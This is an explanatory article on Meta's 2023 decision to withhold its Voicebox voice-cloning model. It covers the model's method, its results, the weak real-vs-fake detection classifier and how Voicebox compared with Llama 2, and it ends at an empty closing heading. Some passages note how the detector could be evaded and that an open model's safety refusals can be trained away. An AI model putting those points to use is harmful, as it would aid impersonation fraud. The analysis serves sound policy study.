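# Meta's Decision to Withhold the Voicebox Speech Model (June 2023)

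## What was Voicebox, and what did Meta publish and keep back?

Voicebox is an AI model that generates speech, announced on 16 June 2023 by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Given about two seconds of a person's recorded voice, it could read new text aloud in a similar voice. It could also replace words in the middle of an existing recording. Voice cloning, or generating new speech that sounds like a particular person, can give a voice back to someone who has lost theirs, but it can also be used for fraud and impersonation. Meta published a research paper and a set of audio samples but withheld the model, citing the risk of misuse. A month later, it made its language model Llama 2 available for download.

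A developer can publish or keep two parts of a trained model, the code and the weights. The code builds, trains and runs the model. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and without them the code produces only noise. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. An open-weight release puts them online for download, often under a licence with conditions. Meta announced Voicebox to researchers in Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), where it declined to release either the model or the code "at this time", leaving open a later release. A shorter post for the general public, Meta's *Introducing Voicebox*, covered the possible uses but did not mention the withholding.

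Meta put the samples on a demonstration page. AI Speech Research's *Voicebox*, a saved copy of the page's text, includes examples of noise removal, edited sentences, texts read in another person's voice, voices transferred to another language, and voices the model made up. Visitors could listen to the samples Meta had chosen but could not submit their own voices. In their research paper, *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) thank nineteen named people and some anonymous volunteers for lending their speech to the demonstration.

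The paper revealed much more than the samples did. It gives the size of each network, the training settings and the mathematics. Outside programmers used it to write their own package, also named *Voicebox*, but they did not have Meta's weights.

Meta also described a detection classifier, a separate model that judges whether a recording is real or machine-generated. Meta AI called the classifier "highly effective" and explained how its researchers had built and tested it, but did not release it that day, and there is no sign that Meta released it later. In January 2024, a team mostly from Meta compared its own system, AudioSeal, with a classifier for Voicebox speech in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024). The code they made public was for AudioSeal, which puts a watermark (an inaudible signal that software can recognize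 later) into generated audio.

### How the model worked

Le and colleagues trained Voicebox on a single task, called infilling, in which the model generates a missing stretch of audio from the surrounding audio and the full transcript. The model works on a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time, rather than directly on sound waves. Each frame of the spectrogram covers a hundredth of a second and holds 80 numbers. An alignment program matches the transcript to the recording and labels each frame with the speech sound, or phone, that the speaker is making at that moment.

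During training, the researchers hid part or all of each recording's spectrogram and had the model fill it in. They hid the whole recording in about three examples out of ten, and a continuous stretch of 70 to 100 percent of it in the rest. The model got the words from the transcript and had to infer everything else from whatever audio remained, including the voice, the manner of speaking, the echo of the room and any background hiss. Nobody had to label the recordings by speaker or mood, so the team could use tens of thousands of hours of ordinary audiobooks instead of small studio collections.

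Voicebox uses two networks. A duration model, with 28 million parameters in the English version, predicts how many frames each phone should last. An audio model with 330 million parameters then generates the frames.

There is no single right way for the audio model to fill a gap, because the same person can say the same sentence in many ways. A network that predicts the frames directly will tend towards an average of those versions. Le and colleagues tested this in smaller training runs. The direct network's speech was as intelligible as speech made with Voicebox's method, but it matched the sample voice less well (0.520 against 0.597 on the similarity score explained below) and sounded much worse to the researchers.

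Their method was flow matching, in which a model learns the velocity that carries random noise to realistic data. Take one number in the spectrogram. Call its true value *x*₁, and draw a random noise value *x*₀. Join the two by a straight line, and let *t* run from 0 at the noise end to 1 at the data end. The position along the line is

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)·*x*₀ + *t*·*x*₁

and the velocity, which stays the same all the way, is

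*u* = *x*₁ − *x*₀.

(The formula in the paper also contains a constant of about 0.00001, which leaves a trace of noise at the end but is negligible here.) Suppose the noise is −1 and the true value is 3. At *t* = 0.25, the position is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving from 0 at this velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the time brings the point to 3, the true value.

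In training, the network receives the position 0, the time 0.25, the phone labels and the audio around the gap, but not the true value. It predicts the velocity, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and 4. Many lines can cross the same point. For example, noise of 1 and a true value of −3 also give position 0 at time 0.25, but with velocity −4. If both cases were equally likely, the best prediction would be 0. The surrounding audio and the transcript make some values far more likely than others, which is how the sample voice influences the result.

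To generate speech, the model starts from pure noise, uses the network to compute a velocity, moves the numbers slightly in that direction, and repeats until *t* reaches 1. The user chooses the number of network evaluations. More evaluations follow the path more closely but take longer.

Voicebox also uses an adjustment called guidance. The network computes the velocity twice, once with the transcript and surrounding audio and once without them, and the program exaggerates the difference. At a strength of 0.7, a common setting in the paper, the program takes 1.7 times the velocity with context and subtracts 0.7 times the velocity without it. This doubles the computing time.

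### From a voice sample to a new sentence

Zero-shot text-to-speech means reading a text aloud in a voice given only by a short sample, with no further training on that speaker. Voicebox does this by treating the requested speech as another gap to fill. A diagram in the conference version of the paper by Le and colleagues shows an example in which a user has a recording of someone saying "Hello world" and wants the same voice to say "Hey folks".

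The program first joins the two texts into "Hello world, hey folks", as if they came from one recording whose second half is missing. It measures how long each phone in "Hello world" lasts in the real recording. The duration model predicts the rest from those lengths, so a fast talker's new speech should also be fast. In the diagram, the two phones of "Hey" get 2 and 4 frames, and the pause before "folks" gets none. The predicted lengths add up to 20 frames, so the program appends a 20-frame blank to the real recording's spectrogram.

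The audio model then fills the blank with noise and turns the noise, step by step, into a spectrogram that fits both the words and the voice. A spectrogram is only a picture of sound, so the last component, the vocoder, converts it into audio.

The remaining abilities need no new training, only a different choice of what to hide. To change "Hello world" into "Hello Tom", the program keeps the frames for "Hello" and replaces those for "world" with a gap of 8 frames, the predicted length of "Tom". The model uses audio from both sides of a gap, so the new word can join smoothly with the speech before and after it. VALL-E, a speech model Microsoft announced in January 2023, could use only the audio that came before.

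Noise removal works the same way. If a dog barks over part of a sentence, the user marks that part, and the model discards it and generates the words again. Le and colleagues added loud noise to half of each test recording, which raised a speech recognizer's error rate to 41.2%. The rate was 2.0% after Voicebox regenerated the noisy parts, and 32.5% after processing by Demucs, a specialized noise-removal model. The comparison favours Voicebox somewhat, since Demucs is not given the transcript or the location of the noise. Voicebox cannot remove a steady hum that runs through a whole recording, because it would have no clean audio to copy from.

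Voicebox can also use a voice sample in one language to produce speech in another, such as a French sample for English text. The multilingual version's training data had no recordings of one speaker using two languages, but the model could still do this because it had learned to take the words from the phone labels and the voice from the audio. If there is no sample and the whole recording is a gap to fill, the model makes up a different voice each time. This speech was varied enough to train other software. A speech recognizer trained only on Voicebox's output got 2.6% of words wrong on clean real recordings, compared with 2.2% for one trained on real speech.

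### Training data and results

The team trained two versions, one on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks and one on 50,000 hours of audiobooks in English, French, German, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese. Meta AI described the recordings as public-domain. The amount of data mattered a great deal for cloning. When Le and colleagues trained smaller models, the similarity score rose from 0.151 with 60 hours of speech to 0.417 with 600 hours, 0.573 with 6,000 and 0.645 with 60,000. Intelligibility hardly changed over the same range. A model can apparently learn to speak clearly from little data, but needs training on many people's voices to imitate a stranger's.

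The main test, in 2023, used short passages from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. For each passage the model received the text and three seconds of the same speaker reading something else. Word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, measures how intelligible the speech is. Speaker similarity measures how closely generated speech matches the sample voice, and higher scores mean a closer match. Listeners also rated 50 clips per system from 1 to 5 for sound quality and likeness to the sample, with ten ratings per clip. YourTTS, the other model in the comparison, was an earlier system that could clone voices in three languages.

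| | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Listeners: quality | Listeners: likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.2% | – | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| Voicebox | 1.9% | 0.681 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 | – | – |
| YourTTS | 7.7% | – | 3.27 | 3.19 |

Voicebox scored much better than VALL-E on intelligibility. It also scored better than the real recordings, but that result is less impressive than it sounds. Le and colleagues warn that a low error rate does not necessarily mean better speech, because speech recognizers make mistakes on whispering and other expressive delivery that human readers use.

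Each similarity figure compares the generated speech with a real sample that the model's own decoder or vocoder has converted to compressed form and back. The two models used different ones, and the paper warns that such scores are then not comparable. In a fairer test, the models had to continue a recording from its first three seconds, and the researchers scored both against the untouched original. Voicebox led by 0.593 to 0.452, so its advantage was real, and the headline figures if anything understate it.

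The sample in Meta's announcement was two seconds long, while the main test used three seconds. Similarity to the sampled voice rose quickly with sample length and then levelled off. Voicebox needed about two thirds as much audio as VALL-E to reach the same similarity score, so with two seconds it could match a voice about as well as VALL-E could with three, but not as well as it could with longer samples.

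The margin was wider across languages. On English, French and Portuguese texts, with samples in all six languages, Voicebox averaged a 5.2% error rate against 10.9% for YourTTS. It did worse when it used an English sample to speak another language. Its error rate on Polish text was 4.0% with a Polish sample and 8.3% with an English one. Le and colleagues suspect this is because over 90% of the training data was English, even in the multilingual version, so the model may continue with English pronunciation after a long English sample.

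Meta also advertised Voicebox as up to 20 times faster than VALL-E. It reached that speed only at its fastest setting, with two evaluations of the network and no guidance, when it generated ten seconds of speech in about 0.31 seconds. VALL-E took 6.2 seconds in a version that Meta's researchers rebuilt themselves, which was faster than the original's 10 seconds. At 64 evaluations, Voicebox was 4% slower than VALL-E. The default was 32 evaluations, and guidance doubled this to 64 passes through the network, so getting the best voices meant losing most or all of the speed advantage. With fewer evaluations, the words stayed intelligible but the speech was less natural and less varied.

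The sound-quality scores of 3.78 and 3.98 are close enough that their margins of error overlap. For likeness, listeners gave 4.01 to a second real recording of the same speaker and 3.71 to Voicebox's imitation, a difference beyond the margins of error, so on average they could hear that something was off. But nobody asked them to pick out the fake, and someone who takes an unexpected phone call has no reference clip for comparison. Gizmodo's reporter found the voices in the announcement video by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "somewhat digital-sounding".

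The training and all these tests used recordings of people reading books aloud. Le and colleagues expected the model to do less well at conversation, which includes laughter and sounds like "um-hmm". A cloned voice on the telephone would presumably need to handle conversation. Users also could not control voice and emotion separately. Voicebox copied everything in a sample at once, so a user could not combine one person's voice from a calm recording with the anger in a recording of someone else.

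## Why did Meta withhold it, and did the detection classifier support the decision?

Meta cited only the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding Voicebox, and never published the analysis behind it. The classifier Meta described gave the decision little support. It separated Voicebox speech from untouched recordings perfectly, probably by detecting traces of the vocoder, but made many mistakes when the real recordings carried the same traces. Those mistakes support withholding the model more strongly than Meta's announcement does.

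### Meta's reasons, from 2023 to 2024

In its post of 16 June 2023, Meta AI cited "the potential risks of misuse" and wrote about balancing openness with responsibility. It did not say who might misuse the model, in what way, or how much harm it expected. The Independent's *Meta reveals new ‘Voicebox’ AI that is too risky to release* noted the omission and listed likely harms from other reports, such as faked videos of news events and scam calls in someone else's voice. Meta also set no conditions for a later release.

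Le and colleagues were a little more specific in their paper's ethical statement, where they wrote of the risks of a model that can generate speech "in the style of arbitrary people". Their worry was imitation, and a model that needs only a few seconds of audio can imitate anyone who has posted a video of themselves speaking. They also thanked two colleagues for discussing "responsible AI studies" and several others for reviews. Some internal discussion evidently took place, but Meta published none of it.

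The version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held that December, adds no reasons for withholding the model. Le and colleagues moved the classifier to an appendix, kept its results unchanged, and replaced "arbitrary people" with "arbitrary users". The new wording fits less well because the people at risk are those whose voices someone else uses.

Meta's later statements were about its release policy or other voice models. In a response for the UK's AI Safety Summit in October, Meta (2023) wrote that not every model suits an open-source licence, but did not say how to tell which ones do. The following March, Meta (2024) told the NTIA, a US agency collecting comments on open-weight models, that it decides case by case. Research models go through a privacy review and a process similar to a university ethics board's, in which researchers try to fix safety problems in the model itself.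 If they cannot yet do so, Meta limits the release of the weights. It did this with Audiobox, a later audio model, because such tools "can raise concerns about voice impersonation or other abuses". The same reasoning would presumably apply to Voicebox.

Meta also told the agency that business needs factor into these decisions, and that a developer may keep a model closed because of what it cost to train. Meta did not connect this to its speech models. A commercial motive for withholding Voicebox is possible, but there is no direct evidence of one.

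The bluntest explanation came from Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, whom Le and colleagues thank for supporting the project. She spoke at Meta's London offices on 9 April 2024 (DailyAI, *Événement Meta AI à Londres*, 2024). According to City AM's *Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept in the ‘clammy hands’*, she said Meta had decided against an open release because "right now the potential for misuse of voice generation technology is too great". The article calls the model only "a speech generation tool", so she may have meant Voicebox or Audiobox. Her reason applies to either, since it was about voice generation technology in general.

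Pineau came closest to stating a condition for release in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview*, from around the middle of 2024. She thought a model should be open when safeguards keep it from causing undue risk. Discussing an unnamed voice model that Meta had "published but not released", she said that no authentication tools could distinguish the generated voice from a genuine recording, and that watermarking was not yet mature enough for Meta to release the model with confidence. This implies that Meta wanted a dependable way to recognize the model's output before releasing it. She did not say how dependable it had to be or who would decide.

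Her answer is hard to reconcile with Meta AI's claim in June 2023 that its classifier was "highly effective". Both statements could be true if the classifier worked on Voicebox speech in the laboratory and Pineau meant the cloned voices people encounter in everyday life. The test results fit that interpretation, but Meta did not explain the difference.

Meta did not provide three things that would let an outsider check the decision. It published no threat model, an account of who would attack, what Voicebox would let them do that existing tools did not, and who would be harmed. It set no level of risk above which it would withhold a model, and it named no condition for releasing Voicebox. This may be partly because the field had no agreed standards. In its filing to the NTIA, Meta asked for standard threat models and thresholds to help it decide "how and whether" to release certain models.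 But Meta could describe risks in detail without such standards, as it did for Llama 2 when it listed the categories of harm it had considered and the kinds of attack its testers had tried. It published no such list for Voicebox.

### How the classifier worked

The classifier is a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and it processes a spectrogram as an image. In each of its six blocks, one set of filters compares three neighbouring moments and another compares three neighbouring frequency bands. The number of filters grows from 64 in the first block to 512 in the last, and the network halves the resolution each time the number grows, so later filters respond to larger patterns. At the end, it combines each filter's strongest response into a single score for "real" or "generated".

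For real speech, Le and colleagues used 100 hours of the English audiobooks on which they had trained Voicebox, and set 2,703 recordings aside for validation. For generated speech, they hid 30%, 50% or 90% of the phones in each recording and had Voicebox fill them in. Because the real and generated clips had the same speakers and words, the classifier could not succeed by associating certain voices or topics with fake speech. The test clips came from a part of LibriSpeech that was not used to train the classifier.

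The network scores short windows of audio. To classify a whole recording, the program slides a window along it in quarter-second steps and averages the scores.

### Two tests with very different results

In the first test, the classifier had to separate Voicebox clips from original recordings. In the second, it had to separate them from real recordings that the researchers had converted to spectrograms and back through the vocoder, without generating any new speech. Recall is the share of generated clips that the classifier caught, and precision is the share of flagged clips that were generated. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

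| Share of phones regenerated | Accuracy against originals | Accuracy against resynthesized audio | Recall against resynthesized audio | Precision against resynthesized audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 79.6% |
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% | 94.2% | 88.1% |

TechRadar's *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release* remarked that "highly effective" is not the same as perfectly effective. The classifier was perfect in the first test, but the way it achieved this is a problem. Le and colleagues report that a model can just as easily separate original recordings from resynthesized ones, although a human spoke every word in both. They conclude that the classifier most likely recognizes artifacts of the vocoder.

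The 30% row supports them. Most of the speech in those clips is the speaker's own, so averaging over windows should have caused errors, as it apparently did in the second test, but it caused none. That makes sense if the whole clip had passed through the vocoder and left traces of it in every window.

A detector that works this way may flag a genuine recording that a program has passed through a similar vocoder, and it may miss a forgery made with a different one. A forger could plausibly switch vocoders, because the vocoder is a separate component, and Le and colleagues compare theirs with another in an appendix. A forger could also paste only the regenerated words into the original recording, which would leave most windows free of traces. The researchers tested neither case.

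The second test removes the vocoder clue, so it better shows whether the classifier can recognize speech generated by Voicebox. The classifier can do this to a degree when Voicebox has regenerated nearly the whole clip. Le and colleagues attribute its weakness on lightly edited clips to their "naive" averaging of scores across windows. For illustration, suppose windows of generated speech score 0.95, windows of real speech score 0.10, and the program calls a clip fake if the average exceeds 0.5. If 90% of the windows are generated, the average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, and the program calls the clip fake. If 30% are generated, the average is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355, and the program calls the clip real, even though the network scored every window correctly.

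A light edit can do as much harm as an invented speech, since changing one word may reverse what a person said. The classifier could flag a clip based on its most suspicious window instead of the average, but this would cause more false alarms. A ten-second clip has about 40 windows. If each window of real speech independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about a third of real clips that long would trigger at least one.

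### False alarms when fakes are rare

Le and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but one can be estimated from their figures. If the 90% row of the second test had 1,000 generated and 1,000 real clips, a recall of 0.942 means that the classifier flagged 942 of the generated clips. A precision of 0.881 means that these made up 88.1% of all the clips it flagged, so it flagged about 1,069 in total (942 ÷ 0.881). The other 127 were real, a false-alarm rate of about 12.7%. The assumption of equal numbers is consistent with the paper, because it gives the same accuracy, 90.7%.

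Outside a test, fakes usually make up much less than half of all clips. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips and 100 of them are fake. At the same rates, the classifier catches about 94 fakes and wrongly flags about 1,260 of the 9,900 real clips. Only about 7% of the roughly 1,354 flagged clips are fake. If the platform deleted every flagged clip, it would delete about 13 real clips for each fake.

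This is the unfavourable case, because most uploaded recordings have not been through a vocoder like Voicebox's. The classifier made almost no errors when tested against original recordings. That test had 2,703 real recordings, so a precision that rounds to 1.000 means at most one false alarm. At that rate, over 95% of the flagged clips in the same example would be fake. The classifier's usefulness depends on which test real-world audio resembles more, and the researchers report no results for compressed, re-recorded or telephone audio that would help to settle this. A platform could also require a higher score before flagging a clip, which would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through.

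The same calculation gives false-alarm rates of 21.3% in the 50% row and 27.2% in the 30% row. Averaging does not obviously explain the difference, because the resynthesized clips contain no generated windows in any row. One classifier with one cut-off should wrongly flag the same share of them each time. Perhaps the team trained a separate classifier for each row. At 30%, most of every "generated" training example would then have been real speech, which could well make it harder for a network to learn to distinguish the two. If so, a better way of combining the windows would fix only part of the problem.

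### What the classifier could contribute

Even a perfect detector of this kind helps mainly after the fact. A social network can scan uploads and label or remove the fakes, and an investigator can examine a suspicious recording. Neither helps someone who answers a call and hears a faked voice of a relative asking for money, because no classifier is running on the call and the money may be gone before anyone checks.

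Le and colleagues also did not test the classifier on speech from other generators, so a negative result would mean at most that a clip did not come from Voicebox. While Meta withheld Voicebox, hardly any of the model's speech was in circulation for the classifier to find. The classifier would have become useful if the model had leaked or Meta had released it.

This suggests a tension in Meta's position. If the classifier was "highly effective", Meta could have released it together with the model. The second test suggests that detection was less reliable, which would make withholding the model more sensible but would also mean that the classifier did little to reduce the risk. Meta could have defended both the "highly effective" claim and the decision to withhold the model by citing a harm that detection cannot prevent, such as telephone fraud, but it named no specific harm in June 2023.

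Meta withheld the model in the same announcement that described the classifier, and did not offer the classifier as grounds for release. Other researchers could use the published design to build their own detectors. Le and colleagues reported the weak results next to the perfect ones and explained why the perfect ones were probably misleading. These points are a good defence of the decision but a weaker defence of the announcement, in which Meta AI presented the classifier as a way "to mitigate these possible future risks" and left out the results of both tests.

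The researchers also proposed going beyond the classifier in future work by training the generator to embed an artificial fingerprint in its speech that software could easily detect and that would not hurt the sound. This could suit an open-weight release better than a watermark added afterwards by a separate program, since anyone running the model on their own computer can skip that program. A fingerprint learned in training would be part of the weights, so a forger would have to alter the model or process its output to remove it.

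## How was the decision received, and how does it fit with releasing Llama?

Most press coverage approved of Meta's caution, and some described the danger more strongly than Meta had. A month later Meta published the weights of Llama 2, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, had to defend opening one model after withholding another. The two decisions are consistent if the rule is to withhold models whose main new ability is to imitate a real person. Meta never stated such a rule, and part of Clegg's case for Llama 2 would also have justified releasing Voicebox.

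### The press in June 2023

The Verge's headline of 17 June, preserved in techyes' copy, *Meta says its new speech-generating AI model is too dangerous*, reported that Meta considered Voicebox "too dangerous for public release". TechRadar used almost the same words, as did Laptop Mag in *You can't use Meta's Voicebox AI*. Meta AI's announcement mentioned "potential risks of misuse" and "unintended harm", but did not use the phrase. "Too dangerous" suggests that someone had measured the danger and found it excessive, and Meta reported no such finding.

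Meta had not named any harms, so reporters suggested some. TechRadar's editor thought that a faked recording of a political leader could start a war. The Stack, a technology news site, raised the concern that a caller could use a chief executive's voice to give an employee instructions. In *Sure, Why Not*, Futurism's Harrison Dupré listed phishing, misinformation and audio pornography, and thought that keeping the model closed could "only be a good thing".

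The security trade press cited actual cases of cloned voices passing security checks. Biometric Update's *Meta declines to make voice tool public* covered the announcement alongside a newsletter from BixeLab, a testing firm that rated the risk of fraud with cloned voices as "high". An Australian journalist had used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, and a British researcher had got into a bank account the same way. Neither man used Voicebox, so tools already in circulation could defeat some voice checks.

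Withholding a voice model was not unusual. SiliconANGLE's *Meta introduces Voicebox, a generative AI model for speech* (2023) pointed out that Microsoft had withheld VALL-E for the same reason. The decision stood out because it came from Meta. The Stack contrasted it with Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI and with the release of LLaMA, Meta's first large language model, four months earlier.

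In its coverage, The Independent swapped the error rates of Voicebox and VALL-E, making Voicebox look worse than VALL-E.

The most suspicious report was Gizmodo's *Meta to Help People Craft More Zuck Deepfakes With ‘Voicebox’ AI*. Its reporter allowed that Meta might be trying to prevent harm, but thought it might equally be saving a "potentially lucrative model" for later. TechRadar's editor praised the caution but doubted it would last once shareholders asked what Voicebox could earn. Neither offered evidence of a planned product. Meta also published a research paper from which outsiders could write their own version, which fits poorly with a plan to protect a trade secret. But Meta withheld the trained weights, and a company can publish a method and still hope to profit from its own trained model.

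Gizmodo also asked which audiobooks Meta had used. A spokesperson said they were "public domain" but would not say where Meta had downloaded them. That answer addresses copyright, but not whether the people who read the books aloud would have agreed to help train a system that imitates voices. Professional narrators also worried about losing work to such systems. Meta cited only the risk of misuse by strangers for withholding Voicebox, and a decision based on that risk alone does not protect narrators if the developer later sells the technology itself.

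### From LLaMA's leak to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. Within days someone had posted the full model online for anyone to download. Fortune (2023) reported in March that the files had reached 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that Meta did not intend to give up open research because of the leak.

In a letter dated 6 June (US Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, asked Zuckerberg to explain himself. They acknowledged that open models let outsiders find flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have expected the leak, and said it appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment beforehand. They argued that a company can correct a model it runs on its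 own servers when people abuse it, whereas a published model stays available to criminals permanently.

Their sixth question applies to Voicebox, although they did not mention it. They asked whether Meta had any policy on when a model should not be public, and suggested two tests: whether the model is highly capable at particular tasks, and how many parameters it has. The two tests lead to opposite decisions here. Voicebox's two networks have about 358 million parameters in total, while the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, nearly 200 times as many, so a size limit would have prevented the release of Llama 2 but not of Voicebox.

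The senators had asked Meta to answer their letter by 15 June, and Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June. There is no evidence that the letter influenced the decision. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 on much looser terms than LLaMA, allowing commercial use and no longer vetting researchers, which suggests that the senators had not made it more cautious in general.

### The argument of 19 July

The day after Llama 2's release, Clegg defended it on the BBC's Today programme. He said that 350 people had stress-tested the model, and he cited Voicebox as proof that Meta did not think every model should be open. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually...*, reported that Clegg also said warnings about human extinction concerned superintelligent systems that did not exist yet. Clegg said that Llama 2 was not such a system because it only guessed the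 next word, and that Meta's models were safer than any other openly released language models.

In the last of these claims, Clegg compared Llama 2 only with other open models, while the senators had compared LLaMA with ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. Even the safest open model can be unsafe to publish.

His remark about stupidity addresses the fear that AI will escape human control, but not the fear of fraud, because a fraudster does not need a clever model. Voicebox only fills gaps in audio and cannot plan, converse or answer a question. Meta still judged it unsuitable for release, so intelligence cannot be why the company treated it differently from Llama.

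Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, objected to the open release of Llama 2 on the same programme. When Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that he wanted to build human-level AI and open-source it, she called the suggestion "so irresponsible", according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*.

Other academics were divided. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports of new Meta large language model, Llama 2* collected comments from twelve, but only Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, discussed Voicebox. He generally favoured opening software because other scientists can then examine it and build on it, and he welcomed Llama 2 with reservations about its undisclosed training data. He thought keeping Voicebox closed was "probably a good idea" because a voice model has more potential for damaging misuse than a language model. He had heard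 of the decision from Clegg's interview and did not explain how he compared the two risks.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, worried about the opposite danger. He said that if only large companies can be trusted with AI, a few firms with "no democratic accountability" end up policing the information society. He was talking about language models, but the Voicebox decision is a fair example of his concern, because Meta made it alone and did not publish its analysis.

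### Could one rule produce both decisions?

Cohn's reason is the most promising basis for a rule, and an example in the senators' letter is a good test of it. The senators reported that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA would write it. Biometric Update described a spoken version of this fraud, in which a caller used a cloned voice to convince an Arizona mother that kidnappers had her daughter. Almost anyone can write the note without help, so a language model saves the fraudster some time. A voice model lets the fraudster do something hardly anyone can do alone, which is to imitate the voice the mother relies on to recognize her daughter.

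Meta's other audio releases fit this explanation. In May 2023 it had openly released Massively Multilingual Speech, a set of speech models that can read text aloud in more than a thousand languages but cannot copy a voice from a sample. In June it openly released MusicGen, which composes music from a written description. Meta was evidently willing to publish models that generate sound, including speech, but Voicebox, unlike these two, could imitate a particular person's voice. The later restriction on Audiobox, for which Meta did cite voice impersonation, follows the same pattern.

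But how direct a harm is doesn't determine how large it is. A scammer can use a language model to write to thousands of victims at once and answer each of them. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that AI-assisted spam and phishing were already rising. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, told GZERO Media that an open language model was a "dream tool" for people who want to deceive voters. Llama 2 might do more total damage even if Voicebox did more damage per use. Meta published no estimate for either, so the rule explains the two decisions but doesn't show that they were right.

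Clegg made a different argument when he said that models were "being open-sourced all the time". If similar models are already public, one more adds little risk. Cohn agreed that other open language models existed, though he thought Llama 2 was among the most powerful. The leaked LLaMA had also been circulating for months.

The same could have been said of voice cloning in June 2023. The developers of YourTTS, the older system in Meta's comparison, had published its weights, and so had the developer of Tortoise, another program that imitates a voice from short recordings. People without technical skill could use commercial websites. In February, Fortune (2023) reported that a doctored video in which President Biden appeared to attack transgender people had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. Its makers had used one of the new tools that simulate a voice in a few clicks.

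A defender of Meta could fairly reply that Voicebox was well ahead of public systems, as its scores against YourTTS suggest. But Llama 2 was also ahead of most public models, which was much of its appeal. To separate the two cases on this basis, Meta would have had to show that Voicebox's lead gave criminals more help than Llama 2's did, and it made no such comparison. Comparing a model with what is already public also creates a problem if every developer does it, because each release then becomes a reason for the next.

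The models also do not differ in whether safeguards would survive release, since neither model's would. Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, and the stress-testing was meant to find requests that got past this training. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away or use the base versions, which Meta also published and which never had the safety training. The licence forbids various uses, but Harris described such terms as warnings that could be enforced only through a lawsuit. Voicebox has no refusals and reads any text in any voice it is given. Any check on consent would have to come from a service built around it, which a person with the weights could bypass. By this standard Meta should have kept both models on its own servers, which is close to what the senators wanted.

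Commercial interest explains why Meta opened Llama better than it explains why Meta withheld Voicebox. According to GZERO Media, Meta felt left behind by ChatGPT in early 2023. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, proposed opening the language model, the legal department warned of trouble with regulators, and Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. Openness would attract engineers and bring in free outside improvements. Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London called the strategy a "brain grab", and Rogoyski suggested that Meta could afford to give models away because its real advantage was the data of more than two billion users.

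These motives would also apply to a speech model. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Voicebox would have attracted engineers and free improvements just as Llama did. Purely commercial motives would therefore have led Meta to release Voicebox, unless it planned to sell the technology or feared a scandal. Fear of a scandal is plausible for a company whose own platforms would carry many of the faked recordings, but it is hard to tell apart from concern about misuse, since both lead to the same decision for nearly the same reason.

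### Meta's policy since 2025

Meta's later general policy, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), would not have covered Voicebox, because it applies only to leading-edge general-purpose models and Voicebox can only produce speech. The framework covers two areas of risk, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Under it, Meta releases models of moderate risk, does not release those of high risk, and stops developing those of critical risk if it cannot reduce the danger.

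Meta's listed risks do not include impersonation. The closest is economic damage from large-scale fraud, and Meta's example is "pig butchering", in which a swindler befriends a victim over weeks or months before taking their money. The scenario requires a model to run the whole scheme, from winning the victim's trust to moving the funds, so a model that only supplied the voice would not qualify.

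A harm counts under the framework only if it is also "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools. This turns Clegg's argument of July 2023 into a formal condition. Fraud with a cloned voice would probably have failed that condition, given the Centrelink and Arizona cases, and it would also have failed the requirement that the outcome be catastrophic. Meta says it assesses other risks elsewhere in its governance programme, but the framework does not give the thresholds for them. A decision like the one on Voicebox would presumably belong in that part of the programme.

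In the same document, Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Zuckerberg was more guarded a few months later, writing in a letter about "personal superintelligence" on 30 July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In January 2024 he had spoken of "responsibly" open-sourcing general intelligence so that everyone could benefit, with no other qualification.

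The second version of the framework, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of human control as a third area of risk and names impersonation, alongside phishing and pig butchering, as a kind of scam that AI might multiply. The outcome must still be large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so a single faked call to one family remains outside the framework's scope. Under the revised "net new" condition, Meta compares against what people could do without general-purpose AI, so it no longer excludes a harm just because rival chatbots have made it easy. Specialized voice-cloning programs would apparently still count as existing tools.

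In 2025, Meta stated that it intended to keep releasing models openly, but that statement no longer appears in the same passage. Meta still describes sharing weights as a benefit, but open release is now one of several options, alongside internal use, limited deployment and closed release. A high-risk model also no longer has to stay inside the company if Meta can show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, through its own apps and did not publish the weights.

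## What became of Voicebox and of voice cloning afterwards?

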